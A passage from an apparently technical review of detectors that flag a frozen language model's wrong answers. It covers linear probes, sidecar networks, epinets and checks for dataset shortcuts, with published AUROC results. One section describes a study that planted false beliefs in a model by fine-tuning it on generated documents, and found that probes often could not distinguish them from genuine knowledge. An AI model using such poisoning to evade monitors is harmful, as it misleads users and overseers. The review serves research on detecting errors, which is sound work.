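| Attention from the end of the prompt to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
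| Hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject's Wikipedia article | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the hidden state at the end of the prompt scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones. Sampling also scored lower on associated errors. When the researchers drew five answers per prompt from LLaMA-3-8B and measured how closely the answers agreed in meaning, the scores were 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

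Part of the difference comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They selected unassociated errors because they depend less on the subject than the average correct answer does, so a detector that picks up this dependence will do well on them. The sorting doesn't explain all of the difference, because the researchers also disturbed the subject's hidden states, a test they had not used for sorting, and the effects on associated errors again resembled those on correct answers.

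Associated errors are more common in answers about well-known people. In the least popular of three groups, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so the associated share of all mistakes rose from about 1% to 29%. A test set full of obscure names will therefore make a detector look better than it would be for users who mostly ask about famous people.

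The detectors' small size doesn't fully explain the problem. Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B itself to decline questions on which it had made associated errors, while keeping its correct answers. It then declined only 33% of new associated-error questions. After similar training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

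They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The results support this, but hidden states still carry some information about truth, since 0.69 is well above guessing. The small networks of Tan and colleagues also had some success with wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample, although those mistakes need not be associated errors.

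In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the role of associations more directly by creating them. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and other attributes, and trained small models on half of them. They varied how strongly a surname predicted an attribute, much as a name ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The detectors they tested included linear probes. Some detectors worked well when surnames predicted nothing, but most failed when the surname determined the attribute in 90% of cases.

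A familiar surname can thus hide that the model has never come across the person, even if its training data contains no false statements. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on real questions put to gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B. The more often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared together in Wikipedia articles, the worse the detectors did. On the questions where they appeared together most often, most detectors were barely better than guessing.

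### Knowledge that the model does not express

Gekhman and colleagues, whose linear probe picked out "Volvo Buses" as the maker of the Volvo B58, reach a more hopeful conclusion about hidden states. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and counting how often the right one gets the higher score:

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

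In the Volvo example, there were two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so *K* was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking the answers by its probability of "True", gave 0.625. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, for a *K* of 1. A model has hidden knowledge in this sense when a method that reads its internal state scores higher than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

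The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. The probe's average *K* was higher than that of the best output-based method for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. The average was 40%, which is equivalent to, for example, *K* rising from 0.5 to 0.7.

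The test questions involved none of the people or things in the training questions, so the probe could not simply have memorised the answers. *LUMOS* (2026) also finds that models encode facts they fail to express, though this gap narrows with scale. In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, it found the gap consistently only for facts that had appeared in the training data.

This result need not contradict Cheang and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. *K* compares answers to the same question, whereas a detector in use must apply one threshold to all questions. Suppose the probe scores a right answer 0.47 and a wrong one 0.02 on the Volvo question, and a right answer 0.95 and a wrong one 0.60 on another question. Then *K* is 1 for both questions, but the AUROC across the four answers is only 0.75, because the wrong answer at 0.60 scores higher than the right one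 at 0.47. A detector that rejected everything below 0.5 would reject the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", and accept the wrong answer to the other question.

Gekhman and colleagues' probe also read the hidden state after the model had processed both the question and a proposed answer, whereas Cheang and colleagues read it before the answer. Checking a proposed answer may reveal knowledge that the model does not use when it generates its own. Gekhman and colleagues also averaged over all kinds of wrong answers, while Cheang and colleagues singled out the kind that most resembles correct recall.

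The 40% is also relative to the model's outputs, so it is weak evidence of how good the probe is in absolute terms. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, the models' average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Always choosing a right answer when there was one would have raised it to 44.3%. So for about a fifth of the questions, the model had written a right answer at least once, but the probe still preferred a wrong one.

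The results are therefore compatible, but they suggest different answers to whether hidden states contain information about truth. "BMW" is a mistake based on a real association, since BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the probe still ranked it below both right answers. However, this is one example that the researchers chose to illustrate their point. A better test would have such a probe rank candidate answers to the questions on which Cheang and colleagues found associated errors.

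### What a small detector can extract

If a model's weights are fixed and it always picks the most probable token, the same prompt always produces the same hidden states and the same answer. As long as the facts don't change, the question alone determines whether that answer is right. The hidden state therefore contains no information about correctness, in Shannon's sense, that the question lacks, so such information can't explain a detector's success.

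Let *C* stand for whether the answer is correct, *Q* for the question and *h* for the hidden states before the answer. The uncertainty about *C* that remains once *Q* is given is zero, so the question carries all the information there is about *C*. If the model answers 70% of questions correctly, this is 0.88 bits per question. And because the model computes *h* from *Q*, the hidden states cannot carry more:

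*I*(*C*; *h*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *Q*) = *H*(*C*)

With random sampling, chance also affects whether a particular answer is right, but the question still fixes the probability.

What the hidden state can offer is the same information in a form that is easier to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much Shannon information as the original text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

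*I<sub>V</sub>*(*X* → *Y*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average of −log₂ *p* that a predictor in the family can achieve when given *X*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the true label. *H<sub>V</sub>*(*Y*) is the lowest average when the predictor is given no input.

Suppose the best linear probe can only split questions into two equal halves, with the model right on 95% of one half and 45% of the other. The probe's average uncertainty about whether the model is right falls from 0.88 to 0.64 bits, so the hidden state contains 0.24 bits of usable information. If an equally simple detector reading the question's words can only find halves with 75% and 65% correct answers, the question contains less than 0.01 bits of usable information. Computation can increase usable information, though not Shannon information, and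 the large model's layers do most of the computation for the probe.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information in a form too complicated for a simple predictor to use much of it. In that case, a sidecar network may succeed where a linear probe fails. But a larger detector can also fit chance patterns in its training data, so it usually needs more labels. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far usable information measured on a sample can differ from the true value. For typical families of predictors, the limit halves when the number of labelled examples quadruples, and it is looser for more complex families.

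A detector can fail even though the question determines whether the model's answer is correct, because the detector needs labeled answers to learn from. A table recording whether the model gets each possible question right would use all the Shannon information, but someone would have to check every answer to build it. A real detector learns from a few hundred or a few thousand checked answers and must find a pattern that also holds for answers nobody has checked.

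Some errors may have no such pattern. If a model were trained only on texts from before 1997, all of which said that the capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty, its answer "Almaty" would have been right in 1996 and wrong in 1998, with the same weights and hidden states. A detector could learn from a label that this answer is wrong, but the label would not help it find other outdated facts that the model had learned just as consistently.

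Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, created models with this kind of false knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes typically bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In tests of most kinds of claim, the models used the false claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and stood by it when told that their recent training had included something false.

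In tests with linear probes, the hidden states for such claims often resembled those for true statements. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. All 40,000 documents agreed with that claim, but the model had learned a great deal of physics that conflicts with it, and its hidden states for the claim remained distinguishable from those for genuine knowledge.

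## Building the detector, from a linear probe to a sidecar network

A frozen model's hidden states can contain signs of an error that a detector can use. Published detectors range from a few thousand parameters to tens of millions. They share most of their method with the linear probe and differ mainly in how much of the frozen model's activity they use as input.

### The recipe for a linear probe

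Training starts with a few thousand questions and the frozen model's graded answers. The researcher runs the model once over each question and answer, and saves the hidden state at one layer and one token. The result is a table with a row for each question, a column for each entry of the hidden state, and a column for the answer's grade, which serves as the label.

The researcher then sets some rows aside. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) used 10,000 trivia questions to fit its detectors, 1,000 to choose settings such as the layer, and 17,944 for the final test. A model may have 36 layers or more. If a researcher trained a probe on each and reported the best test score, that score would be too high, because some layer would do well on those particular questions by luck.

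Some entries of a hidden state vary much more than others. To put them on the same scale, the researcher subtracts each entry's mean and divides by its standard deviation, computing both from the training examples only. The linear probe then uses the standardised hidden state *x* to compute the probability that the answer is correct, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

Suppose a hidden state had only three entries, 3.0, −1.0 and 0.5. If the columns' averages are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 and their standard deviations are 0.5, 4.0 and 0.25, the standardised entries are 2.0, −0.5 and 2.0. With weights of −0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.2, the sum is

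(−0.8 × 2.0) + (0.4 × −0.5) + (0.3 × 2.0) + 0.2 = −1.0

and *p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.0) = 0.27. The probe thus gives the answer a 27% chance of being correct.

A program finds good weights by starting with arbitrary ones and correcting them. The loss on each example is −ln of the probability the probe gave the true label. If the answer above was wrong, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. The program reduces the loss by subtracting from each weight a small multiple of (*p* − *y*) times the matching entry, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become −0.85, 0.41 and 0.25, the constant becomes 0.17, and *p* falls from 0.27 to 0.22. The program repeats this over all the examples until the total loss stops falling.

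With 4,096 weights and a few thousand examples, the program can fit the training labels very closely by exploiting coincidences. The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = −Σ ln(probability of the true label) + λ Σ *w*²

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three data sets, and found that the penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952.

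### Before or after the answer

A detector can run as soon as the frozen model has processed the question, or after the model has answered. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two options in *HALT* (also cited as *DRIFT*), using three models and four sets of questions. They sampled one answer per question, had GPT-4o grade it, and trained detectors with 3 to 37 million parameters on hidden states from a middle layer.

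Reading the answer as well as the question raised the detector's AUROC by 0.01 to 0.07 in all twelve combinations of model and data set. For Qwen2.5-7B on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, it rose from 0.87 to 0.94. Even with the question alone, the detector outperformed semantic entropy in eleven of the twelve combinations, although semantic entropy requires several complete answers.

A detector that reads only the question can run while the frozen model is writing, so the system can act on a poor score almost immediately. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that the detector adds less than a thousandth of the computation the model needs to generate one token. This can be true only of their smallest detectors, since one with 37 million parameters is about a two-hundredth the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the extra computation is negligible either way.

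They also tested having Qwen2.5-7B leave the riskiest trivia questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 85.7% on all questions to 97.7% on the 40% with the best scores. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the same model an accuracy of 56.7% on TriviaQA, not 85.7%.

### Which layer and which token

In most of these experiments, the best layer lies between the middle of the model and the end. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a separate detector on every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and AUROC peaked around layer 20 of 28. They suggest that the last layers prepare the next token and discard information not needed for it. The peak came at about layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and between layers 18 and 20 of 26 in Gemma-3-4B.

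Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer's position was more consistent across models when counted back from the last layer than when measured as a fraction of the model's depth. In Qwen3 models with 28, 36 and 64 layers, the best layer was typically 7 to 11 layers from the end. LLaMA-2-7B doesn't fit this pattern, so testing each model's layers is safer.

A poor choice of layer may reduce performance only slightly. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, against 0.952 for the best layer in each case. They developed LayerMix to find good layers without looking at the test questions. It splits the training data into five parts and scores each layer by training a probe on four parts and testing it on the fifth, repeating this so that each part is used once for testing. It then trains a regularised probe on each of the five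 best layers and averages the probes' probabilities.

LayerMix scored 0.954, and the additional work took about 35 seconds. Averaging probes from all layers scored lower, at 0.944, because many layers contain a weaker signal. LayerMix is only slightly better than a single well-chosen layer, so its main benefit is that nobody has to choose the layer.

The choice of tokens also made only a small difference for short answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared detectors on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B. A small network had an AUROC of 0.932 when it read only the last token, 0.921 with the average over all tokens, and 0.909 with the largest value of each entry across tokens. A small transformer that read every token and learned how much weight to give each one scored 0.940.

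### Adding layers and adding inputs

The recipe draws heavily on SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They gave a language model true and false statements that it had not written, recorded its hidden states at various layers, and trained a detector on those states to tell the true statements from the false ones. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* describes this detector as a three-layer perceptron, which passes the hidden state through extra layers before producing the score, whereas Lee and colleagues call it a logistic regression.

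Ready-made statements are easy to label because the researcher already knows which ones are false. But a detector trained on them learns how the model responds to someone else's mistakes, and the model's internal state may be different when it makes its own. Researchers therefore often train newer detectors on the frozen model's own answers.

Mrykhin and Malykh add inputs before the first layer instead of adding layers after the hidden state. Their prompt embedding probe puts a few trainable vectors, typically five, in front of the question. Each has the same length as the model's token vectors but need not match any real word. The frozen model processes them along with the text, which changes the later hidden states, and a linear probe reads one of those states. Training adjusts both the vectors and the probe. With five vectors and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, there are 24,577 trainable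 parameters.

On Qwen3-8B, this raised the AUROC over a linear probe from 0.76 to 0.86 on trivia, from 0.78 to 0.84 on school mathematics, and from 0.70 to 0.73 on medical questions. The improvement was statistically reliable in eight of nine combinations of model and data set. Even when it ran before the model answered, the prompt embedding probe did better in eight of nine cases than a linear probe with access to the answer.

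However, the linear probes may have been easy to beat. Mrykhin and Malykh used a penalty about a thousand times weaker than the one Lee and colleagues chose. Their linear probes also got worse on trivia and mathematics as the frozen model grew, as one would expect if longer hidden states gave the probes more chance patterns to fit. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

Prompt embedding probes also require much more computation than one would expect from their parameter count. A linear probe trains on saved hidden states in seconds, but each change to the prompt vectors requires running the whole frozen model again. Training took about 85 minutes on one large GPU for Qwen3-8B on trivia, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on mathematics. When the probe is used, the frozen model must process the text a second time with the added vectors. Including the vectors while the model writes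 the answer would avoid this second pass, but might change the answer.

### Attention and output probabilities

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so a single score for the whole text is of limited use. The detectors in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, called uncertainty heads, score each claim separately. For every token, an uncertainty head takes as input the large model's attention weights from that token to a few preceding tokens, in every layer, and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer combines these inputs across the text, with the claim's tokens marked, then averages its results over those tokens and outputs a score.

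The training texts were mostly biographies that the frozen model had written in response to 3,300 prompts. GPT-4o split them into single claims and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or too general to judge, which cost about $100 per model. The head has around 10 million parameters and increases computing time by 5%.

With Mistral 7B, the head scored 0.66 on new biographies, against 0.54 for SAPLMA and 0.50 for the best method that needed no training. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 0.29, because 29% of the claims are unsupported.

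The researchers chose to leave out hidden states. On the data they used to choose settings, a head that used attention and probabilities scored 0.64, but adding hidden states lowered the score to 0.59. Heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while heads with attention could train for ten passes without overfitting. This is probably because hidden states contain so much information about a text's subject that the head can memorise the people in it.

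LOS-Net, which Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, uses even less information from the large model. It has about 1 million parameters and uses only the large model's output probabilities. For each token of the answer, it takes the 1,000 highest probabilities in order, plus the probability and rank of the token the large model chose.

The full list shows how probability is divided among the tokens that were not chosen. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, one alternative may have nearly all the rest, or many unlikely alternatives may share it. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues gave the network only the chosen tokens' probabilities and ranks, the AUROC for Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, fell from 0.73 to 0.70.

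They also compared LOS-Net with detectors that read hidden states:

| Frozen model and task | LOS-Net | Detector on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, roles in films | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B, tone of film reviews | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B, roles in films | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, tone of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.81 |

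LOS-Net clearly outperformed hidden states only on judging whether a film review is positive, which hardly depends on stored facts. On the two factual tasks, hidden states were as good or better, but the results were close enough to suggest that much of the information a detector finds in hidden states is also present in the shape of the output probabilities. This is useful for commercial models that reveal a few probabilities but no hidden states. With only the top ten probabilities per token, LOS-Net still scored 0.72 on HotpotQA with Mistral 7B.

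### Gnosis

Gnosis, the 5-million-parameter sidecar network by Ghasemabadi and Niu, has to judge answers that include long mathematical reasoning, so it first shrinks its input. It pools the last layer's hidden states, however many there are, into 192 positions. It also reduces each attention map, which has a row and a column for every token, to a 256-by-256 grid. Ghasemabadi and Niu found that they could use the attention maps from only one layer in five.

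One half of Gnosis, with 2.6 million parameters, processes the hidden states. It first reduces the hidden state at each position to 192 numbers. Small filters compare neighbouring positions at several distances to pick up local irregularities. Attention steps then compare all positions with one another, and a final step combines them into a short summary, using learned weights that favour the most informative positions.

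The other half has 1.4 million parameters and processes the attention maps. A small image-recognition network extracts patterns from each map, and fixed formulas measure properties such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it goes to nearby tokens. Gnosis arranges the results in a table with a row for each layer and a column for each attention head, one of the parallel attention computations within a layer. Further filters run along the rows and columns, and a pooling step again produces a summary. A final small network uses the two summaries to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

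Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate Gnosis detector for each frozen model, on about 14,000 competition math problems and 40,000 questions from TriviaQA. The frozen model wrote two answers to each problem and one to each trivia question, and a program graded them against the reference answers. For gpt-oss-20B, the largest model, generating the answers and training the detector took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost $25.

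The tests used new competition problems, new trivia questions, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects that was not in the training data. For the frozen model Qwen3 1.7B, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Gnosis with hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gnosis with attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
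| Small network on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Attention maps help most with mathematics. On trivia, where mistakes usually come from missing facts, adding them to the hidden states gives no improvement. Results for the uncertainty heads were the reverse, perhaps because Gnosis trained on tens of thousands of different questions, which makes memorising subjects less useful.

Gnosis's lead over simpler methods depends on the frozen model. On TriviaQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens has an AUROC of only 0.63 for Qwen3 1.7B, far below Gnosis, but 0.79 for gpt-oss-20B, close to Gnosis's 0.83. On MMLU-Pro, the lead is larger for gpt-oss-20B (0.75 against 0.65) than for Qwen3 1.7B (0.80 against 0.73). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that graded the same answers, did better than Gnosis on gpt-oss-20B's answers in mathematics (0.92 against 0.85) and MMLU-Pro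 (0.78 against 0.75).

All these scores leave out responses without a valid final answer. Such responses made up less than 12% of the total for most combinations of model and test, but 36% for Qwen3 8B on mathematics. A deployed system would have to handle them separately, although an empty response is easy to spot.

Gnosis shrinks every answer to the same size, so it takes about 25 milliseconds to judge an answer of either 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 0.9 seconds for the shorter answer and 2.5 seconds for the longer one. Gnosis also works on unfinished answers, although it was trained only on complete ones. With the first 40% of an answer, it was nearly as accurate as with the whole answer, so a system could use it to stop a failing attempt early.

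Ghasemabadi and Niu also applied the detector trained on Qwen3 1.7B, without further training, to answers from larger models of the same family. On the 4-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering, it scored 0.93 on mathematics, 0.86 on trivia and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro. A detector trained on that model scored 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the transferred detector scored 0.84 on trivia, against 0.86 for one trained on that model. Transfer worked less well between models that write in different styles, such as one that reasons at length and one that answers directly.

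The paper doesn't specify which model's hidden states the transferred detector reads. The three models' hidden states have different lengths, so a detector built for one can't use another's without adjustment. The simplest explanation is that the 1.7-billion-parameter model processed the larger models' answers and the detector read its hidden states. In that case, the result would show that a small model can detect a larger model's mistakes from the text, but not that the models' internal states are alike.

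### Epinets

None of these detectors shows why it gives a probability near 0.5. Its training data may include many similar questions, half of which the frozen model answered correctly, or it may include none. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) presents a small add-on network, the epinet, designed to distinguish these cases.

An epinet reads features from a larger base network, such as its last hidden layer, together with a list of random numbers *z*, called the epistemic index. The combined output is a sum of three terms:

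*f*(*x*, *z*) = *μ*(*x*) + *σ*<sub>L</sub>(*φ*(*x*), *z*) + *σ*<sub>P</sub>(*φ*(*x*), *z*)

Here *μ* is the base network's output, *φ*(*x*) stands for the features, *σ*<sub>L</sub> is a trainable network that starts with values near zero, and *σ*<sub>P</sub> is the prior network, whose random weights never change. Before training, the output varies with *z* only because of the prior network. Training then pushes the sum towards the right label for many values of *z*, so the trainable network learns to cancel the prior network's variation where there are plenty of examples. The variation remains where there are no examples to train on.

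Suppose the base network outputs 0 and *z* can take two values, one making the prior network add 1 and the other making it add −1. On a familiar kind of question that the model answers correctly half the time, the trainable network learns to add −1 and 1, respectively. The sum is 0 for both values of *z*, so both probabilities are 0.5. On an unfamiliar kind of question, the trainable network still adds about 0, so the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. They also average 0.5, but the spread between them shows that more examples could change the prediction.

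The features also pass through a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat them as fixed when computing weight updates. This keeps the epinet's training from changing the base network through the features. The stop-gradient makes no difference if the base network is frozen, as a large language model would be here.

Osband and colleagues proved that in a simple linear case, as the index gets longer, the variation across *z* approaches the exact uncertainty that probability theory prescribes. They also attached an epinet to a frozen image classifier. It hardly changed the accuracy on single images, but it gave better joint predictions (the probabilities that several labels occur together) than an ensemble of 100 separately trained classifiers, using fewer parameters than two of them. Joint predictions reveal missing knowledge because, when a lack of examples causes the doubt, learning one label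 changes what to expect of the next. In the example above, two answers to the unfamiliar kind of question have a 61% chance of being both right or both wrong, compared with 50% for the familiar kind.

If an epinet were attached to a frozen language model, the spread of its predictions would shrink as it got more labelled examples. These examples are graded answers, not the text from which the language model learned its facts. A large spread would therefore mean that the detector has seen few similar questions, which is useful to know but isn't about what the language model knows. A small spread around a low probability of a correct answer would mean that the language model reliably gets such questions wrong, which is useful evidence of what it doesn't know.

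Researchers have mostly used epinets on language models to decide which data to label. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), Osband, Asghari and colleagues added one to BERT, an early language model, and trained first on the examples whose predictions were most uncertain. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached its usual accuracy with half the labels. *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) proposed an epinet to help Llama-2 make fewer things up, and *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) used similar networks to represent uncertainty about which responses people prefer.

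Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, took this last idea much further. They attached 100 prior networks and 100 trainable ones to a reward model based on Gemma 9B, increasing its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, a language model wrote 16 responses, and the system requested a judgment on the pair for which the 100 predictions differed most. With fewer than 20,000 judgments, their method trained the language model as well as a standard method with 200,000. However, a larger model simulated the human judgments, and part of the gain came from other changes to the training. The experiment shows such networks can work at this scale, but it doesn't test whether they can flag wrong answers.

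### Whether complexity pays

Lee and colleagues argue that most of the complexity in recent detectors is unnecessary. They averaged the hidden states of true and false answers separately, then subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction, which they call the mean shift. Scoring each answer by how far its hidden state lies along this direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834, although the direction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states.

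When they removed this direction from the data, the AUROC of a linear classifier fell to 0.499. This drop follows from the mathematics, though they take it as proof that the direction is necessary. Once right and wrong answers have the same average, the corrections from the two groups cancel at every weight, so a linear classifier does best on its training data by setting all its weights to zero. This would happen even if the hidden states contained a more complicated signal that a larger network could use.

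The regularised probe scores higher than the mean shift (0.952 against 0.834) largely because it can correct for the influence of the subject. Suppose one entry of the hidden state tends to be higher for false answers but also varies with the subject, while another varies only with the subject. The mean shift uses only the first entry. A probe can subtract the second from the first, which removes the subject's influence and makes true and false answers easier to tell apart. When Lee and colleagues applied a standard statistical method that makes such corrections, the AUROC rose to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

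The comparison with other detectors is stronger evidence for using a simple one. The regularised linear probe matched or beat twelve alternative designs. LayerMix also scored higher than CLAP, a network that learns how much attention to give each layer (0.954 versus 0.928).

However, the data sets in these experiments supplied both true and false answers to the same questions, and the model only read them. In a fully paired data set, the question reveals nothing about the label, so a detector that read only the question would score 0.5. A probe trained this way learns how the model reacts to a false answer, not whether the model could have answered the question. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to this setting and mention other research in which small networks beat linear probes on text the model wrote itself.

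The frozen models that Gnosis monitors write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and a mistake can occur anywhere in it. The hidden state at the last token may contain little trace of an error made thousands of tokens earlier. Ghasemabadi and Niu tested a simpler version that averages the hidden states and feeds the result to a small network. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, against 0.92 for the hidden-state half of Gnosis. The order and position of the signals therefore seem to matter in long reasoning, and a larger detector can use them.

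The evidence on short factual answers is mixed. Bhatnagar and colleagues improved the AUROC on TriviaQA by less than 0.01 by reading all the tokens instead of only the last one, whereas Gnosis beat a small network that read only the final token by 0.16. The two studies used different frozen models and different layers, and Bhatnagar and colleagues chose a middle layer that worked well. Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with a strongly regularised probe on several middle layers, the design that did best for Lee and colleagues. Until someone tests both on the same answers, it makes sense to start with the linear probe for short factual questions and to use a sidecar network only if it does clearly better on held-out data.

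## Checking that the detector does not rely on shortcuts in the data

A detector can do well on held-out questions without learning anything about what the frozen model knows. These questions usually come from the same data set as the training questions, so a shortcut learned in training works on them too. The shortcut may be the question's topic or type, how well known its subject is, the length of the answer, or a difference in wording between right and wrong answers.

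### What topic alone can achieve

Suppose a frozen model answers 500 geography questions, 450 of them correctly, and 500 questions about local history, 100 of them correctly. A detector that recognises only the topic gives every history answer the same high error score and every geography answer the same low one. The 450 wrong answers and 550 right ones form 247,500 pairs. In 180,000 of these, the wrong answer is about history and the right one about geography, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 62,500 pairs, both answers are on the same topic and have the same score, which counts as half a success. In the other 5,000, the order is wrong. The AUROC is therefore

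(180,000 + 0.5 × 62,500) / 247,500 = 0.85

Many published detectors score no higher overall, but this one does no better than chance within each topic. It would reject all 100 correct history answers. Its AUROC also depends on the mix of questions, and drops to 0.66 with 900 history questions and 100 on geography, even though the model and the detector are the same.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Its three categories of questions had 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5% correct answers. A probe on the hidden states predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best method that used just the prompt. On questions about obscure facts, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences are within the noise. The probe also predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned something after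 the model's training data ended, but simple features of the text were about 95% accurate because the questions mentioned the year.

### How much the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measures how much of a detector's score comes from the question. It uses Sentence-BERT, a second model that turns a sentence into a vector reflecting its meaning. Sentence-BERT has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can recognise topics and types of question but can store few facts. Seo, Lee and Yeo trained a small network to predict from this vector whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer the question correctly, and a second network of the same design to predict this from LLaMA's hidden state just before the answer. They subtracted the first network's AUROC from the second's to estimate how much the detector gains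 from LLaMA's own state.

A detector given only the question achieved an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six data sets. Seo and colleagues identify several causes. ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, includes one about which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. Only "physics" counts as correct, although he was also a mathematician. A detector can therefore learn to predict a wrong answer whenever a question is about someone's field of work. In Mintaka, a more varied set, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of yes-no questions but only 40% of questions with numerical answers.

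They then removed some of these cues, by dropping certain types of question and by testing the detector on topics that did not occur in training:

| Data set | AUROC from the question | AUROC from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA without comparison questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 |
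| Mintaka without yes-no and numerical questions, new topics | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, reading the hidden states improved the AUROC by only 0.06 over applying Sentence-BERT to the question. Both scores fell on new topics, but the gap between them roughly doubled. The gap also widened on HotpotQA but shrank on Explain. The hidden states therefore contain information that Sentence-BERT cannot get from the question, but much less than a score of 0.89 suggests.

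The subtraction is rough. Sentence-BERT may miss cues that a stronger model would catch, such as how famous a person is, and in that case the remainder still includes shortcuts. The remainder can also be too small, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. In one task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the label depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, and the identifier alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.98. Adding hidden states to the other predictors improved the AUROC by less than 0.005 on this task, but by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, where there was more room for improvement.

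Seo and colleagues also tried a detector that has less access to the topic. They told the model to answer in one word and gave the detector only the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Without this instruction, answers often begin by repeating a name from the question, so the first token carries little information about what the model knows. This detector scored only 0.69 on the original ParaRel, but on new topics it scored 0.73, slightly above the detector that read hidden states.

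### Answers that the model did not write

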